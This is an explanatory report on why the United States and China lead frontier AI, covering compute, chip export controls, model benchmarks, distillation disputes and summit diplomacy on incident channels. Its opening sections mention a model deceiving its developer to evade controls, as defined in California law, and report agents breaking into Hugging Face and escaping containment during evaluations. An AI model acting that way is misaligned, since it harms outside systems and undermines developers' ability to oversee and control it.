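# Why the United States and China Lead Frontier AI, and How Their Rivalry Shapes Responses to Safety Incidents

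## Frontier models, safety incidents and arms races: the basic terms

Developers in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The companies compete for customers, and the governments compete for economic and military power. Both competitions continued in 2026, when AI systems broke into computers without authorisation. Whether either country could slow down, alone or with the other, became a subject of summit diplomacy that year. People debating this use several terms loosely, especially "arms race".

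### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at the time. SB 53, California's 2025 law on large AI developers, uses a cruder definition. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law defines a frontier model as a broad "foundation" model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Because that threshold is fixed while the frontier advances, a model can meet the legal definition and still be well behind the best. The largest training runs probably passed the threshold in 2025, according to an international scientific review summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A high-end AI chip from 2023 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps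 40 per cent of that in practice, so ten thousand of them would need roughly nine to ten months to perform 10^26 operations. With their servers and cooling, they would draw over ten megawatts throughout. Someone has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity before the model earns anything. The developer also needs huge collections of text, code and images, and researchers who can get more out of the same hardware, increasingly by refining a model after its main training.

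### What counts as a safety incident

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system, through its own behaviour or through misuse, causes or nearly causes serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions, which differ on whether near harm counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording several other bodies have borrowed, counts an event only if it has led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in much the same way and gives companies between two and fifteen days to report one. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also accepts events that nearly caused harm.

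California's definition falls in between. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. But a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even if no one is hurt, as long as this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of its law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

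An agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions with software tools and little human direction. If an agent breaks out of a test and enters a stranger's servers but hurts nobody, European law may well require no report, and whether California law requires one could depend on what the test was for. Reading the law narrowly has some merit, since a legal duty needs a trigger that a company can recognise within days, but it loses information about incidents that cause no harm. Mature high-risk industries routinely record near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

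Three kinds of incident matter for relations between Washington and Beijing:

- Unexpected behaviour by a system under test: in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, as VOA relates from a Reuters report.
- Deliberate misuse by people: in November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage.
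- Error in military use: a targeting system takes a bus for a missile launcher, and the crew fires. (This example is hypothetical.)

Each kind of incident has a different remedy. A developer can contain its tests better, a company can check its customers more carefully, and an army can test a system for longer before trusting it. Reporting laws do not cover all three equally. The text of SB 53, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, so an honest mistake by American forces using a frontier model would probably fall outside much of the reporting duty. Specialists also distinguish safety from security. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, defines safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders.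 A single incident can involve both. If an agent attacks somebody else's servers, its developer has had a safety failure and the owner of the servers has had a security breach.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that she divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI. The division is sensible once the facts are known, but a government affected by an incident may not know which kind it is facing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, and said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 is meant for such moments, though Stephen Wu, an investor,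 wondered in the same article whether its text even defines an "incident".

### Arms races and security dilemmas

Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly than newspapers do. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. Under this definition, an arms race occurs when two or more states of roughly comparable strength shape their defence policies around each other and raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic politics. Wallace took growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation as normal, and growth in an arms race as above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War are classic cases. Other scholars set a different threshold or none, but most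 definitions include a rapid rise in spending or forces.

Military AI spending did not meet this definition, at least in 2021. The article cites an estimate of $5 billion for American defence research on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. That share does not measure growth, which the definition requires, and a small budget line can double every year. But the conclusion still holds, because doubling $5 billion would have raised total defence spending by less than 1 per cent. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), took up the same theme in CNAS's *Artificial intelligence arms race does not exist* (2021). In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to whichever military's organisation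 learns to use the technology.

The idea of a security dilemma fits better, and it needs no spending threshold. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observed that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety "decrease the security of others", even if it intends no harm. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also threaten Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British thought it would let the German army cross the sea. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but he thought the British overlooked how their own ships looked to Germany. The political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure can sometimes be useful because it may deter an attack. When the rival responds by arming itself, however, both states end up with more arms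 and no more safety.

A document that Jervis reprints in a footnote is a closer parallel to AI because it concerns a technology with civilian uses. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Building one would give Britain a defensive advantage if Russia did not build, while a railway built by Russia alone would give Russia an offensive advantage. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It omitted the possibility that neither side would build, which, as Jervis remarks, strongly biased the analysis.

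Governments order missiles for a single purpose, whereas private companies build frontier models for profit and sell them for office work, programming and medical research as well as for defence. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), notes that the leading firms are not making weapons and treats revenue and market share as the most reliable measures of their success. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. But industrial technology also affected military power. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 per cent in Russia, and military power followed economic power. A government can therefore accept that AI is not a weapon and still fear coming second.

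Progress in AI is also hard to observe from outside. Inspectors can count ships and ballistic missiles, but satellites can show only the size of a data centre, not how capable the model inside it is. Even when figures are published, CEPA finds so little agreement on which ones matter that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants". This makes the security dilemma worse, because it is most intense when nobody can tell defensive means from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. A state that restrained its AI development would have trouble proving it.

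### The race between companies and the race between states

Companies compete for customers, investors and researchers, and an American developer's closest rival is often another American developer. States compete for economic and military power, using tools that no company has, such as export controls (rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it), public money and military purchasing. Officials may describe either competition inaccurately.

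Haste can reduce safety in both. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* warns of armies fielding AI before they have finished testing it, and cites the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, as a precedent. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. The same condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. This is good evidence that hurry shortens testing, but weaker evidence about rivalry, because the programme manager blamed a funding deadline and not a foreign competitor. Specialists have not settled how much of the danger comes from racing itself. One of the questions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, is whether the greatest risks lie in the race or in the ambiguous period before AI reaches general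 human ability.

A company that pauses after its system has done harm may lose customers to domestic rivals that carry on. A national regulator, the only body that could bind every company in the country, could solve that problem by stopping them all at once. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares this to the circuit breakers that financial regulators use to halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, but notes that no regulator has authority over states. A national regulator may therefore refuse to stop companies at home, on the ground that companies abroad would keep going.

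American officials have made this argument. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, quotes Vice President JD Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (the initials stand for the People's Republic of China). Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth said that in military AI "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", a poor match between what a system does and what people want from it. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, wanted to beat China through innovation and avoid burdening developers. It is hard to know whether this argument is the real reason for light regulation, since people in the private sector use it too, and companies might dislike regulation even if they weren't competing with China.

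Companies can also be an obstacle. If the two governments agreed on limits, they would still have to make their own developers comply while those developers competed with one another. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even an exchange of warnings would first require each country to have a system that obliges major companies to report serious incidents. A formal race model can show when each side would prefer to slow down, but the result depends on whether its players are firms or states.

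### From November 2025 to the Miami summit

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their meetings and the incidents occurred in the following order.

- November 2025: Anthropic reports the use of Claude for espionage.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
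- July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face. Australia later says that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclose that their agents escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Ben Hayum of CNAS.
- Late September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, see no formal AI agreement as the summit closes, but both governments' statements record a decision to set up an AI dialogue and an incident channel.
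- 2–3 November 2026: American and Chinese defence officials hold the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication, as reported in UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.
- 10 November 2026: US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the planned channel in a New York speech; the date is from EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).
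- 16 November 2026: the US Commerce Department restricts remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Beijing objects, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for coordination to keep AI under human control.
- 14 and 15 December 2026: the G20, the group of major economies, is due to meet at Trump National Doral, a resort in the Miami area that the Trump family owns, as WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) reports. Trump and Xi expect to meet there again.

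## How the United States leads and China stays close behind

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, yet its best models are only months ahead. Much of the dispute over American chip controls is about how both can be true.

### Computing power, electricity, money and people

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest count of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. In October 2026 Epoch, a research group that tracks the industry, used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch count, for May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's AI clusters (large groups of linked chips) and China 15 per cent. The later count follows shipments,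 while the earlier one adds up the clusters that researchers had identified, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that China's share fell. Researchers miss some Chinese clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in this kind of data as lower bounds.

Smuggling makes both counts less certain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit of compute.) Malaysia seems to be one route, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from there in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If 660,000 is a third, China had around two million H100-equivalents. That would be about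 12 per cent of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for the whole world, which is fairly close to the customs-based figure.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership does not determine who uses the chips, because cloud companies rent computing power to customers in other countries. A Chinese developer, for example, can train a model on a machine in Malaysia.

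The difference is wider still at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has been expanding since 2023. Epoch uses satellite images of the cooling towers, company disclosures and other evidence to estimate its capacity in August 2026 at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its cost at $6.4 billion. That capacity is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger is growing fast, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, but the 141,000 that Epoch projects for early 2028 would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

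China's clearest advantage is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. It also builds quickly. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a data-centre contractor's blog post, quotes Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, as saying that American data centres take three years while China can put up a hospital in a weekend. Plentiful power doesn't solve China's shortage of chips, but it does make Huawei's inefficient chips practical to use. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts of power supply for computing per H100-equivalent, whereas a server full of actual H100s needs about 1.3 per chip.

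Investment is harder to compare. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), which summarises the Stanford index, puts private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion. Introl cites a Goldman Sachs projection that Chinese internet companies would spend $70 billion on data centres in 2026. These figures measure different things, because private investment excludes both state funds, which matter more in China, and what established companies spend from their own profits. Revenue is easier to compare. According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, and a developer with less revenue has less to spend on its next model.

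The two countries are much closer in research. China leads in publications, with 41 per cent of top papers according to Caixin Global's summary. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a set of slides from the bank MUFG, cites a count by The Economist that puts both countries well ahead of others in top AI researchers. The count is based on where people work, so a researcher who has moved from Beijing to California counts as American. MUFG is less impressed by Chinese patents, because Chinese applicants file fewer than a tenth of them abroad. Paper counts are also an imperfect measure of research, because the leading companies no longer publish their best methods.

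Domestic chip output is China's weakest input. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million. For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its 2026 output would equal only 880,000 H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. Nvidia also has American competitors. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in TPUs, the chips that Google designs for itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei is expected to make all year. However, the American lead depends on Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip.

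### How far behind the Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models up to December 2025 trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The following scores come from a later edition of the index, which runs into May 2026.

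| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind (US) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind (US) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | Alibaba (China) | 20 April 2026 | 150.2 |
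| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI (US) | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

The estimated lag in months depends on how it is measured. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models in jumps, so a lagging model rarely has an exact equal among the leader's earlier models. Kimi K2.6, for example, scores above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, so it was more than eight months behind when measured from GPT-5 and five months behind when measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Scaling01 would rather fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 95 per cent range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of most of the American models above.

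Epoch AI's most quoted figure for 2026 is smaller. It found that since January the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. This is only roughly the gap between the United States and China, though people often treat it as that gap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It would miss a strong Chinese model that its developer kept closed and would count an open American one.

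The US government's estimate of the gap is twice as long. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

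In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model was only about two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test built by CAISI, the scores were 44 and 78. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, because the questions leak into training data. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance. It belongs to the department that administers the chip controls, so readers may want independent confirmation, but it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond before drawing conclusions.

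By contrast, Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the Stanford index's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model just 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026. This suggests that, for many purposes, a user would hardly notice which country's model was answering. But a percentage lead on a test is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores rise. On Epoch's index, GPT-5.5 Pro is also only about 5 per cent ahead of Kimi K2.6, and American developers took months to gain those few points.

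In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks only. The same month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released on 16 July, and found it significantly less capable at cyber work than the newest frontier models. This result is directly relevant to break-ins by AI agents, but it doesn't measure a model's ability in chemistry or translation.

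All of these figures compare released models. If an American company holds back its best system for half a year, the true gap is longer than the figures show, but a Chinese company could also be holding back its best system. The figures also leave out price. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher.

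### How the chip controls work

Export controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to restrict both China's purchases of advanced chips and its ability to make them, and it tightened both restrictions a year later. BIS mainly measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. Exporters need a licence to sell China chips above the TPP limit. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for Chinese customers, including the H20.

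In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more manufacturing equipment to its export controls, and extended its jurisdiction to more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. The supply of HBM is now the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which about 750,000 would use slower, ordinary memory. Roughly 430,000 would use HBM from a foreign stockpile or HBM smuggled in 2025, another 80,000 would use newly smuggled HBM, and only about 240,000 would use Chinese-made HBM.

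The US government has repeatedly changed its mind about how good a chip China may buy. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences even for the H20, and a few months later it agreed to grant them. But Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended that July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. In December 2025 Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory. Sellers must show that exports to China will not reduce supply to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

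All these rules applied to the chip itself. Epoch AI explains that American law generally allowed a Malaysian company to buy Nvidia's best processors and rent them to a Chinese developer over the internet, subject to sanctions lists and some limits on end use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found no caps on such rentals, even for chips much more powerful than the H200, and no public figure for their volume, which the cloud companies may know but do not publish.

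BIS moved to close this route on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this with about 750 H100s or H200s. Several features make the rule hard to evade:

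- Linked data centres count as one, and access through an intermediary counts too, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).
- Chips already in place can come under the rule if the data centre later starts serving a Chinese customer on that scale.
- If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
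- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports.

Companies can apply for licences under the rule, and BIS will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems like those online shops use are exempt. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that nobody ever enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule will also affect companies in friendly countries, such as Israeli chip designers, which face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

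How strict the threshold is depends on what it is meant to prevent. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in California's definition of a frontier model. But Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with only 4.2 × 10^24 operations, which the same chips could perform in a little over five months. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the threshold and still train a model that was quite good in 2025, but it could not run the many experiments that come before such a model or serve millions of users afterwards.

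Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed". Beijing warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, The Straits Times reports.

### Do the controls preserve the lead?

The argument for the controls starts with scale. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. This is plausible, since by Epoch's numbers that many H200s would equal more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. The paper also argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that Nvidia is ahead by a factor of about 25, but the case for the controls doesn't depend on this second claim.

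Chinese developers prefer Nvidia's chips to domestic ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them. When they have to use Chinese chips instead, the work takes more of their engineers' time.

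The opposing worry is that the controls hand Huawei customers whom Nvidia would have kept, and there is decent evidence for this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that after the restrictions on the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Huawei's output will nearly double in 2026. According to Geopolitechs, a Huawei executive claims that Chinese chip firms have largely overcome the American restrictions. The delivery company Meituan has announced that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if it made nothing else. However, a die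 needs memory to be a usable AI chip, and Huawei lacks that memory.

The H200 is the nearest thing to a test. Washington allowed its sale to China, but Bessent reports a "paucity of orders", which he attributes to China building its own chip industry. He is an interested party, and other explanations are possible. Until November, for example, a Chinese company could rent better chips abroad. If he is right, though, Beijing now wants self-reliance even when Nvidia's chips are available, and loosening the controls would do little to win the market back. China was also never likely to receive CFR's three million H200s if his explanation is correct.

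On balance, the controls seem to have given Huawei a larger share of a smaller total. Epoch estimates that, using only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028, and that its chips would stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. The forecast assumes that China cannot build its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, before 2030, and would change if China managed it sooner.

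It is less clear whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they were always aimed at AI and only incidentally at semiconductors. If so, the best measure of their effect is the gap between American and Chinese models, which has not obviously widened. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months for 2023 to 2025 on Epoch's index and by about eight months in CAISI's test of April 2026. The gap might have closed without the controls, but there is no way to test this. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* found Chinese technology leaders tempering hopes of overtaking the United States.

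A compute lead also matters after a model is trained. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, which was too optimistic about China on most of the measures above. It also argued that the more important American advantage was total computing capacity. Training a model happens once, but each user and agent needs computing power for as long as the model is running. A country with seven times the chips can run far more copies of an equally good model.

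### How Chinese developers manage with less

Efficient training explains much of how China stays close behind. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5. It estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as many, and Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, about 86 times as many. Yet half a year after Grok 4's release, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly above it on Epoch's index and slightly below GPT-5. Epoch labels both American estimates speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide difference.

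One technique behind such savings is the "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each word it processes. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time, so each step takes less than a tenth of the arithmetic that the full set would need. American developers make such savings too. According to Stanford HAI, the American model OLMo 3.1 Think does about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. A follower also saves money because it knows before it spends anything that a goal is reachable, and often roughly how to reach it. The operation counts above leave out failed experiments, and the leader has to pay for more of those.

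Releasing a model's weights also helps Moonshot reach users around the world with fewer chips of its own, because any company with suitable hardware can run the model. Outside programmers adapt the model for free. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that adoption of open-weight models that need little compute is growing, and that Chinese chips already run some popular models. But open release loses Moonshot revenue, since customers who can download a model don't have to pay its developer.

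The most bitter dispute is over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap version of a large one. American companies object when a competitor does it to theirs, which their terms of service forbid. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. American officials have made similar allegations.

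DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. In material that accompanied its September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it said that the web pages it had collected contained text written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have indirectly acquired some of their knowledge. This is plausible because such text is common online, but it would not explain thousands of fake accounts. The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Critics of the American companies add that those companies trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

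Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, it is hard to say how much the Chinese companies gained. At one or two thousand tokens (word fragments) each, 16 million exchanges come to perhaps 16 to 32 billion tokens, while a large model's main training uses more than ten trillion. Distillation on this scale could not replace that training, but it could save a lot of work in the later stage, when developers teach a model to reason, write code and use tools, and a small number of good examples can make a large difference. A Chinese developer can distil only models that American companies already sell access to, so the method is much better suited to keeping up than to overtaking.

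## Why no third country has caught up: Mistral and other contenders

In late 2026 the strongest AI model from outside the United States and China was probably Mistral Large 4, built by the Paris company Mistral AI. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first among such models in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Arthur Mensch, who used to work at Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in 2023 with two former Meta researchers. t3n's *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026) notes Mistral's reputation as the European Union's only globally competitive AI developer. Evidence that a third country is catching up would most likely appear in Mistral's results.

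### How Large 4 compares with the leaders

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 to paying programmers on 6 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It published them on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model is a mixture of experts with about a trillion parameters. At each step it uses four of its 128 specialised sub-networks plus one shared one, or about 52 billion parameters. Its licence lets companies retrain the model and use it commercially, but anyone selling access to it as a service must first buy a separate licence from Mistral.

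Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index at the end of October. Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models, so the scores below all come from version 5.0. Raschka recorded Large 4's score on 2 November, and ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports the others.

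| Model | Developer | Score | Weights in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 | Promised by 4 November |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 36 | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 | Open |
| Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 | Open |

Large 4 scores less than half as high as the leader and ten points below Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models. It does best on office work and worst on science, where it scores 13 out of 100 in Raschka's breakdown. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* still listed its score as 26 on 2 December, on a slightly revised version of the index. By then OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba had released newer models, so the gap has probably grown.

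Mistral is much closer to the Chinese open-weight models, but it trails them too. A rough check on only one pair of models suggests that this deficit is real, and not a result of Chinese developers tuning their models to public test questions. Private questions or hidden answers make up 60 per cent of the weight in version 5.0 of the index, so if tuning explained the Chinese lead, the Chinese models should have lost more points than Mistral's when the index changed. Both models lost 13 points, with GLM-5.3 falling from 45 to 32 and Mistral's Large 4 preview from 38 to 25.

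Mistral appears to be months behind Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was released on 16 July and scored 44 on the old index. More than eleven weeks later, Mistral's preview scored 38, though that was slightly better than the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral is also behind on cost. Tom's Hardware gives $1.13 per test task for the preview at list price, compared with 25 cents for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a third of the parameters and scored four points higher.

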